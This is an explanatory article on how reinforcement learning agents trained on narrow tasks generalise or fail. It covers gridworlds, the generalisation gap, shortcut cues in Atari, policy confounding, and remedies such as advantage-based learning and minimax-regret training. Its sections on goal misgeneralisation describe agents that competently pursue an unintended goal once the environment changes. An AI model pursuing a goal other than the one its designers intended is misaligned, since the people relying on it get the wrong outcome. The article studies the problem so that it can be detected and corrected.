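# Generalisation and specialisation in reinforcement learning agents trained on narrow tasks

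## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to be specialised or general?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards for some of the results, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. People use this method to train game players, robot controllers and language models. Training usually covers far fewer environments than the agent may later encounter. An agent that has mastered its training environments can still do badly after a small change, such as moving the goal a few squares.

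An agent trained on one kind of environment is a specialist, and an agent trained on several kinds is a generalist. These terms describe only the training. A specialist may perform better in the kind of environment it was trained on than any generalist could, or it may have learned the wrong thing. The two cases are hard to tell apart if we measure only how much worse the agent scores in other environments.

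### A goal in the top-right corner

A gridworld is an environment of square cells through which an agent moves one cell at a time. In this example, the grid is five cells by five, and the agent starts each episode (one run from start to finish) in the bottom-left cell. The state, or the situation the agent is in, consists of the agent's cell and the goal's cell. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The episode also ends after 100 steps if the agent has not reached the goal. During training, the goal is always in the top-right corner.

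A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma per step. If gamma is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. The corner is eight steps from the start, so the best possible return is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward. For an agent that plays perfectly, a cell next to the goal has a value of 1 and the starting cell has a value of 0.48. A Q-value is the return expected after taking a particular action in a particular state. Going up from the starting cell has a Q-value of 0.48, because it begins a shortest route. Going left hits the wall and wastes a step, so its Q-value is 0.9 times 0.48, or 0.43. An agent with correct Q-values only has to pick the action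 with the highest one, and many learning algorithms work by estimating Q-values from experience.

The policy "go up and right" moves up until it meets the wall, then right until it meets the wall. The policy "go to the goal" looks up the goal's position, then closes the vertical distance, then the horizontal one. When the goal is in the top-right corner, both policies make the same eight moves and score 0.48, so no score from this environment could distinguish between the two.

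The policies "go to the goal" and "go up and right" produce different behaviour when the goal moves to the bottom-right corner. An agent following the first reaches the goal in four steps and earns a return of 0.73. An agent following the second goes to the empty top-right corner, pushes against the wall until time runs out, and earns nothing. If the goal moves to the top-left corner, both agents earn 0.73, because that cell is on the second agent's route to the top-right corner. A tester who tried only that change would conclude that both policies generalise.

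*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network agent trained to find a piece of cheese in newly generated mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the agent still navigated unfamiliar mazes well, but it went to the corner. It had generalised over wall layouts but not over goal positions, so calling an agent general means little without specifying what it generalises over.

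A trained network also need not follow either of the two policies consistently. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. In some new mazes the network went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese.

The corner is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason it is right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition under which training cannot expose a shortcut. An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal, such as reaching the corner, is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such an environment never penalises a policy for pursuing the substitute perfectly. Even when a few training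 environments do distinguish the goals, the agent may still learn the wrong one. In the paper's cheese gridworld, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

### Environments as a family

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extends this model to a family of environments that share the same states and actions. It adds a set C of contexts and a function that assigns to each context c an ordinary Markov decision process M(c) with its own probabilities, rewards and starting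 distribution. The context can change only between episodes. The paper's motivating example is a website whose visitors differ in age or device. The site may not know these features, but they stay the same throughout a visit.

In the five-by-five grid, the context is the goal's cell, so there are 24 contexts, one for every cell except the start. A context can include more than the goal's cell. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) used a gridworld of four rooms where the context is the agent's starting cell, the direction it faces, the goal's cell and the positions of the doorways. They trained on 40 of these combinations and tested on 40 others.

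*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes generalising across contexts from generalising across the states of a single environment. The policy "go up and right" generalises across states because it takes a shortest route to the corner from any cell in the grid, and it fails only when the context changes.

To test whether an agent generalises, a researcher chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. Testing is zero-shot when the agent gets no further training in the test contexts. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) gives the example of a four-legged robot that enters a world with unknown gravity or friction and must succeed on its first attempt. The policy may still respond to earlier observations from the same episode. This set-up remains the usual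 one in the field, according to *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of agents that learn models of their environments.

An unseen context can be in or out of the training distribution, which consists of the contexts that training can draw and how often it draws each one. Suppose a trainer picks 15 of the 24 goal cells at random. The other nine are unseen but in distribution, because a different draw would have included them. If the trainer only ever puts the goal in the top row, a goal in the bottom row is out of distribution, because further sampling could never produce it. In the maze experiment, the new wall layouts were in distribution and the moved cheese was out of distribution.

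*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) gives standard examples of generalisation within and outside the training distribution. In the Procgen video games, agents train on 200 fixed levels and are tested on the full range of levels that the same generator can produce. A robot that learns in simulation and then works in the real world is operating outside its training distribution. Some studies measure both kinds of generalisation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee et al., 2026) samples 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing within the distribution and 20 for testing outside it, with no context in more than one set.

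### The generalisation gap

Write R(π, C) for the return that policy π earns on average over the contexts in C. The generalisation gap, in the form that Kirk and colleagues give, is

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

Suppose the training context is the top-right corner and the test contexts are the other 23 goal cells. The policy "go up and right" passes through seven of those 23 cells. It earns a return of 0.48 in training and an average of 0.23 across all the test contexts, so its gap is 0.25.

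The gap is easy to misread. Kirk and colleagues warn that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero. A policy that always pushes left also has a gap of zero, because it earns nothing in any context. Differences in difficulty between contexts also distort the gap. "Go to the goal" averages 0.74 on the test contexts and so has a gap of minus 0.26, but only because the other cells are closer to the start than the corner is. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as an extra one, for breaking ties or for cases where someone needs assurance that results after deployment will stay close to those in training.

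Measuring regret corrects for some contexts being harder than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define regret as how far a return falls below the best possible return in the same context. "Go to the goal" has no regret in any cell, while "go up and right" has none at home and an average of 0.51 elsewhere.

### Trade-off or failure

Subtracting one score from the other loses information, so it is better to keep both. A chart can show them, with the score on the training tasks on the horizontal axis and the score on other tasks on the vertical axis. An agent that does well on all tasks is at the upper right, one that does well only on its training tasks is at the lower right, and one that gives up points on its training tasks to gain points on others is towards the upper left.

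Research on agents with several objectives provides a rule for comparing two points on such a chart. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) defines one policy as dominating another if it scores at least as well on every objective and the two do not tie on all of them. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier. Two agents represent a trade-off only if neither dominates the other. An agent that scores lower than another on both axes, or ties on one and scores lower on the other, is the worse agent, even if it is called specialised.

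The grid can produce both cases. Suppose the agent can no longer see the goal and notices it only when stepping on it. It then can't follow the rule "go to the goal", but it can still search. A spiral search goes up the left side, along the top, down the right side, back along the bottom and then inwards. A row-by-row sweep starts along the bottom and reaches the top-right corner last.

| Policy | Needs to see the goal | Score at home | Score elsewhere | Gap |
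|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Go up and right | no | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Spiral | no | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Row-by-row sweep | no | 0.09 | 0.40 | −0.31 |
| Push left forever | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Go up and right" is a failure even for an agent that cannot see the goal, because the spiral earns the same return when the goal is in the corner and a higher return when it is elsewhere. The spiral and the sweep present a real but lopsided trade-off, since the sweep gives up most of its return for the corner goal to gain about 0.02 elsewhere. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable here, because every route that enters a new cell on each of its 24 steps collects the same total return over the 24 possible goals, about 9.2. If such a route reaches the corner sooner, it gains return for that goal but loses the same amount across the other 23.

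Once the agent can see the goal, "go to the goal" dominates every other policy in the table, so the trade-off disappears. Whether generality involves a trade-off therefore depends on which policies the agent can follow, and so on what it can observe. It also depends on which states the agent distinguishes, since an agent may treat many states as one, which is called state abstraction.

Benad and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of environment family. In an overlapping family, such as one where only gravity or mass varies, a single policy that ignores the context can do well in every context. In a non-overlapping family, any policy with neither the context nor a memory must lose a noticeable amount of reward in at least one context. Their main example is a motor whose commands have the opposite effect in some episodes. Only agents that cannot tell which case they are in lose reward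 this way. Their proposed method infers the context from recent moves, and on unseen contexts it scored 58.1% higher on average than training on random contexts without such inference.

The vertical axis also needs a label, because "elsewhere" can mean any set of contexts. Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve generalisation in all settings, and expect that improving it in some could worsen it in others.

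### Why specialising can be sensible

If an environment never changes, an agent loses nothing by relying on its specific details and may gain a lot. In the emulator that researchers used to test agents on Atari games, almost every game started from the same state and responded identically to the same actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this. It stores the histories it has tried and follows the best one found so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that estimates Q-values from the screen.

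The researchers then gave the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one. The Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. Both algorithms learned afresh under the new rule, so the experiment compares ways of learning and is not a zero-shot test. On the two axes, Asterix is a trade-off, and so is Space Invaders, where the Brute also beat DQN without the random repeats and lost to it with them. In the other three games tried, Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest, DQN scored higher under both conditions, so memorising was a failure there rather than a trade-off. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* also reproduces a comparison by Hausknecht and Stone across 61 Atari games, between an agent that evolved by memorising and one that evolved with random disturbances. The latter did worse in the unchanging games but held up better when randomness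 was added.

Sometimes an agent's performance on other tasks does not matter. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to continue training an openly available language model on a single problem, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. One task was to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The trained model produced one that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. The aim was a single record-breaking solution, so the model did not have to be good at other problems, or even at this one on average, and nobody had to run it again afterwards.

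## In what ways do agents fail when the environment changes slightly?

An agent can lose most of its score after a small change to its environment for several reasons. It may have memorised its training layouts. It may rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right action, or on a habit that works only along its usual route. It may also keep all its skill but pursue the wrong goal. Each of these produces a generalisation gap, so the gap alone does not identify the cause, and a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

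### Memorised layouts

Researchers once commonly reported an agent's score only in the environments it had trained in. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed that an agent can get the best possible score in those environments and still do badly in similar new ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 gridworld mazes containing objects with positive and negative rewards, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator. The best possible score was always 2.1. In the simplest type of maze, agents reached 2.1 in training regardless of the number of mazes. On new mazes, agents trained on 10 averaged less than zero, while agents trained on 10,000 averaged about 2.

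The researchers then made general rules useless by reversing the reward of every object with probability one half in each training maze, so an object that was good in one maze could be bad in the next. The reversals stayed the same whenever a maze reappeared, so an agent could score well only by remembering which objects were good in which maze. The agents did this almost perfectly for up to 1,000 mazes, scoring 2.0 or more, and still scored more than 1 with 10,000. On new mazes they scored below zero.

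The overfitting in these agents showed up only in new mazes. Zhang and colleagues added random starting positions to the training mazes, along with the random action repeats that defeated the Brute in Atari games, but the overfitted agents kept their high scores. One wrong move can spoil the rest of the Brute's stored sequence, whereas a network chooses each move from the current picture of the maze. If a repeated action carries the agent one cell too far, it is still in a maze it has memorised and can correct its course.

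The type of network also mattered. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about an object in one cell carries over to other cells. A fully connected network doesn't have this built in. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, the convolutional agents averaged 2.0 on new mazes and the fully connected agents 1.6. On 10,000 mazes with randomly reversed rewards, the fully connected agents had the slightly higher training score, 1.3 against 1.2. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the convolutional network, it memorised better without generalising worse, scoring 1.6 on the random mazes and still averaging 2.0 on new ordinary ones.

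### Shortcuts

In the mazes with random rewards, an agent could learn only the individual layouts. Most games, by contrast, have rules that hold throughout, and an agent may learn one that works for the wrong reason.

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. In 2024 Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents positioned their own paddle by the opponent's, and played worse when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the network had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would also expect for an agent that followed the ball.

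Blüml, Tatai and colleagues looked for shortcuts across many games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They built HackAtari, which contains more than 200 variations on 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game runs. In one variation of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball is no harder to hit, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicates the ball's position when the agent has to respond.

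Most of the variations make a game easier. In the modified Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In the modified Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone. If an agent's score falls in a harder game, the agent may have relied on a shortcut, or it may lack the skill the harder game requires. A fall in an easier game rules out the second explanation.

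To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people and chose 15 games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with their score recorded, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, and much better in 11. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

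The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the other deep agents and learns from many copies of a game at once, was the most robust of them. Its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents' scores fell further. Even so, in a wider comparison over 17 games, IMPALA's average score on the variations was still above that of expert human players.

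The human comparison has a weakness because everyone played the original game first. Practice may explain some of their improvement, although tiredness would have had the opposite effect. The agents' drops in score are also open to interpretation, because an easier game can still be unfamiliar. A network that has never seen a stationary car may respond badly to it even if it didn't rely on any particular shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut is strongest where the variation removes one specific cue, as it does in Pong. A policy that followed the ball could win the original game and keep winning when the opponent's paddle froze, so the Pong agent's drop in score is a failure rather than a trade-off.

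One partial remedy is to give the agent a list of objects, with their positions, colours and sizes, instead of raw pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several such object-centred agents and found that changes of colour hardly affected them. The best of these, SCoBots, which choose their actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game played still caused large drops in the object-centred agents' scores. A list of objects makes it easier to ignore colour and background, but in Pong the list includes the opponent's paddle, which a policy can still use as a shortcut.

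### Habits

The programmers of Pong created the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that an agent can also create such a link through its own behaviour, which they call policy confounding. An agent's policy determines which situations it visits. Once the agent settles on one route, it can infer some features of its situation from others, and its network may stop using the redundant ones, even though they may be essential off the route.

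Their simplest example is Key2Door, a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right end. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version with cells numbered from 0 to 6 for a follow-up study. The agent observes which cell it is in and whether it has the key. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without, and it loses 0.01 on every step. In training, it always starts in cell 2.

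The best policy is to go left for the key and then right to the door. The agent passes through cells 1 and 2 first without the key and then with it, so in those cells it has to check whether it has the key. It reaches cells 3 to 6 only after collecting the key, so there it can choose the correct action from its position alone and ignore the key observation without losing reward. For the test, the researcher starts the agent in cell 6 without the key. It should go back left to get the key, but an agent that has stopped using the key observation goes right, reaches the door without the key, and earns no reward.

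Suau and colleagues define the problem using the do-operator, a notation from the study of cause and effect. Writing do(X) means that someone sets X from outside, as opposed to merely observing it. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent still uses, which here is only its cell. The policy π confounds this state abstraction if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

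or if the same kind of mismatch occurs in the probabilities of the next state. When an agent following the best policy is in cell 6, it always has the key, and moving right earns 1. When a researcher puts an agent in cell 6, it may or may not have the key, and moving right earns either 1 or 0.

This failure can occur even in a familiar environment. During training, an agent could have reached cell 6 without the key by walking to the right from its starting position, and it probably did so early on, when it was still trying actions at random. Suau and colleagues therefore treat this as a special case of out-of-distribution failure, which they call a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation.

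A second example, Frozen T-Maze, involves memory. A coloured signal at the start shows which of two goals gives a reward and which gives a penalty. If an agent always takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, it can stop storing the signal in memory, because its position carries the same information. In the test, a patch of ice pushes the agent from one path to the other, and it then goes to the goal that matches its new path, which is the wrong one.

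The researchers trained agents in three such gridworlds with two algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO learns only from experience that its current policy has just produced, while DQN also learns from older experience stored in a replay buffer. With PPO, the return in the changed environments rose at first, then fell with more training as the agent settled on one route. DQN stayed at the best possible return in both the original and the changed environments, apparently because its buffer still held experience from earlier policies. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN also began to fail in the changed T-Maze.

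Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones stopped PPO from deteriorating in Frozen T-Maze, but random noise did not always prevent the habit in Key2Door. Too much noise can also change which policy is best, which limits this remedy.

### Learning from advantages

The 2025 follow-up proposes a different remedy, which changes how the agent learns from each experience. PPO is a policy-gradient method. For each action the agent has taken, such methods adjust the policy in proportion to some measure of how good the action was, which can be the Q-value. In cell 6, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. With this measure, experiences of moving right with the key make that action more likely, while experiences of moving right without the key have no effect because the adjustment is multiplied by zero.

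The alternative is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s)).$$

Here V is an average over all the situations the agent treats as one. Suau worked out the numbers for an agent in cell 6 that distinguishes situations only by cell. Each row of the table describes a policy that picks the best action with a given probability.

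| Probability of the best action | Chance of having the key in cell 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row, but the advantages change as the policy improves. Moving right with the key becomes routine and each new instance barely changes the policy, while moving right without the key becomes rare and each instance strongly reduces the agent's tendency to move right.

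Suau proves that this holds in general. Let P be the probability of one particular combination of state and action, among all the combinations that the agent's abstraction lumps together. Let Q̃ be the average Q-value of the other combinations, weighted by how often they occur. Then

$$A(s,a) = (1-P)\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr).$$

In the first row of the table, the agent has the key 83.2% of the time and moves right half the time, so P is 0.416. The other combinations have an average Q-value of 0.477. Multiplying 0.584 (1 − P) by 0.523 (1 − 0.477) gives the advantage of 0.305. The factor 1 − P reduces the influence of whatever the agent does most often.

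With unlimited experience, training on Q-values or on advantages would work equally well, because both give the same policy update on average. But each real update uses a limited batch, which may not include any visits to cell 6 without the key. Without those visits to counteract it, training on Q-values reinforces moving right. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in two of the three gridworlds but had little effect in Frozen T-Maze.

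In all three, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the changed environments, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the changed ones. Yet PPO normally uses advantages, and the PPO agents in the 2023 study failed. Suau attributes this to normalisation. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch so that they always have the same spread, which makes them large again when nearly all of them are tiny. When Suau compared PPO with and without normalisation in Key2Door, the normalised version failed the test.

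In these gridworlds, the agents that handled the changes better also performed just as well in the training environment, so ignoring redundant observations was a failure rather than a trade-off. Suau and colleagues point out that ignoring them can still make sense for an agent short of memory, computing power or data. The evidence for the remedy comes only from three small environments, all designed to expose the problem, and Suau and colleagues draw no conclusion about larger ones.

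### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The maze agent that ran to the empty corner when the cheese was elsewhere had lost none of its ability to navigate. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the test environment. Under one explanation, the path comes from an agent that is maximising some reward function, though not necessarily the right one. Under the other, it comes from an arbitrary policy with no goal. If the agent earns little reward, but its paths are on average more probable under the first explanation,

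$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

then the case counts as goal misgeneralisation.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. Placing the coin at a random location in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

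Langosco and colleagues also looked at the two parts of the CoinRun agent's network separately. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated values had learned to assign high value to a particular place in the level. An agent's "goal" therefore describes its behaviour and need not correspond to any single thing inside the network.

It can also be ambiguous which visual feature defines the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so the choice depended on which was easier for the network to learn. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same preference for colour in a simpler five-by-five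 maze. In a maze that small, even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. An agent that reaches an object may therefore have neither skill nor a preference, and experimenters need to measure the two separately.

### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question of colour and shape on a much larger scale. They trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then gave copies of each agent a second stage of training on one of eight goals. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

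They then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Adding one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen as a goal brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. In most pairs, the agent had trained on neither object, so there was no correct choice and the tests measured only its preferences.

Most of the agents' choices in such tests were consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating. They then used these scores to predict the agent's choices in the remaining pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object 89.7% of the time. This figure includes another 190 agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

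Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour on average, the opposite of the earlier result, but the preference varied with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses were the most influential feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Langosco and colleagues compared only one pair of colours and one pair of shapes, so their result may reflect those particular objects. The two studies also used different networks and images.

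Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less of a preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red, but it preferred crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

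Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients, which simulates an agent's training using a far smaller model. The agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, whereas the model has ten numbers, equal to the number of colours and shapes, collected in a vector w. It gives an object with features φ the value

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where the matrix S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much of the gain spreads to other features. The higher an object's value, the more likely the simulated agent is to go to it. The model goes through the stages of training in order. In each stage it adjusts w to make the goal more likely to be reached, and it stops when the goal's value reaches a fixed ceiling. The next stage starts from the resulting w. Brown and Young fitted S, the ceiling and a common starting value to the observed choices, and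 used the same 57 fitted numbers for every agent.

If the fitted model starts from zero and trains on a red cross, a blue cross ends up with about 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond with about 29%. The model also accounts for earlier training, because a second stage adds only as much value as the new goal needs to reach the ceiling. If an agent already values red, a red cross starts partway to the ceiling, so the cross shape gains less value. The second stage doesn't specifically remove the value of blue or of diamonds, so those preferences can persist.

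The model predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order matters in some pairs of goals but explains little of the overall variation. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages far better than chance. All the agents used the same algorithm and the same type of network, and each had only one training run.

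### Training where regret is highest

A designer who already suspects that the coin's position is the problem can fix it by moving the coin in some training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a form of training that searches for such levels automatically. An agent that runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere earns far less than the best possible return. This gap is called regret, so a search for mazes with high regret should find the ones that reveal the mistake.

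Ordinary training can leave the mistake uncorrected because it maximises average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that fails completely in those mazes loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of training levels that reveal the mistake is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible average return, then some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment.

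Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is lowest in the worst case:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi; \Lambda),$$

where G is the average regret of policy π over a mixture of levels Λ. The researchers prove that a policy within a margin ε of the best on this measure is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in training. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. In a case like the five-by-five grid with an invisible goal, every policy has some regret for some goal positions, and the guarantee weakens by the amount that no policy can avoid. The method can remove a failure, but it cannot remove a real trade-off.

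Regret-based methods keep a collection of levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them repeatedly. The more advanced methods also edit these levels to produce similar ones. In the gridworld with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods led to the right goal when only 1% of the mazes were revealing, while ordinary training still failed. The strongest version calculated the best possible return in each level exactly. It was robust in all three of the paper's gridworlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. When there were no revealing levels, it worked only if its edits could create some.

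Outside such experiments, regret can rarely be calculated exactly, and a poor estimate can make matters worse. In the gridworld Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. The levels that could expose a mistaken goal had 10 keys and 3 chests, where an agent that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time gathering more than it needed. The practical version of the method estimates the best possible return in a level from the agent's highest return there so far. With only 3 chests, the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, so its estimated regret was low in the levels where the mistake would show. The method that edits levels then did worse than ordinary training.

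## Why can the best policy in training be a poor policy elsewhere?

An agent can learn the best policy for its training environments and still do badly in a new one, even if it has picked up no shortcuts or bad habits. During training it can learn exactly where everything is, so it never needs to plan for being wrong. In an unfamiliar environment it will sometimes be wrong, so the best policy there allows for mistakes.

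*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find and enter the otter enclosure. Each zoo supplies a hand-drawn map showing where the otters are. The robot can follow the map, or it can peek through the windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so following the map succeeds more often than peeking in those zoos. But it may misread maps from new zoos, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking is the better policy there, although it was worse in every training zoo. With enough training zoos, the robot would learn to read new maps too, and following the map would be the better policy in new zoos as well.

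### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see everything that determines what happens next. Most card games are like this, because players cannot see each other's hands. The zoo map contains all the information the robot needs, so the zoo is not a POMDP in the usual sense. But a robot that cannot interpret the map is no better off than one that cannot see it. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability, and they define a POMDP to describe it.

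The agent starts with a prior P(M), which assigns a probability to each possible environment M. Each M is a hypothesis about what every action does in every context, including contexts the agent has never met. Training supplies evidence D, which rules out some hypotheses and leaves a posterior P(M | D). In the epistemic POMDP, each episode takes place in a single M drawn from this posterior. The agent observes the ordinary state, but not which M it is in.

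The main result is that, if the true environment really does come from the prior, then for every policy π

$$J_{M^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right].$$

Here J is the expected return. The left side is the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test time, given the evidence from training. The policy that does best in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best available policy for generalising.

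The proof is short because the definition makes the two sides the same average. The result is useful because what researchers already knew about POMDPs carries over. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises. In a POMDP, the best policy generally has to remember what has happened so far, and the best policy without a memory may have to randomise. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, had already proposed searching among randomised policies when an agent cannot see the full state. An algorithm that treats its training environments as an ordinary Markov decision process gains nothing in training by learning to remember or randomise. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the same argument to language models, which can fully satisfy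 the usual training objective by memorising the answers to their training questions and so have no incentive to reflect and try again.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses which of ten labels is correct. If it is wrong, it loses one point and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. The researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until its attempts ran out. They compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and with one that worked down the labels from the most likely to the least. All three did equally well in training, so repeating the guess brought no benefit there, and both alternatives did better on new pictures.

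### Two possible exits

Suppose an agent is in an unfamiliar maze. Judging from its training, the exit is on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. Trying the wrong side uses up a step and doesn't change what the agent sees.

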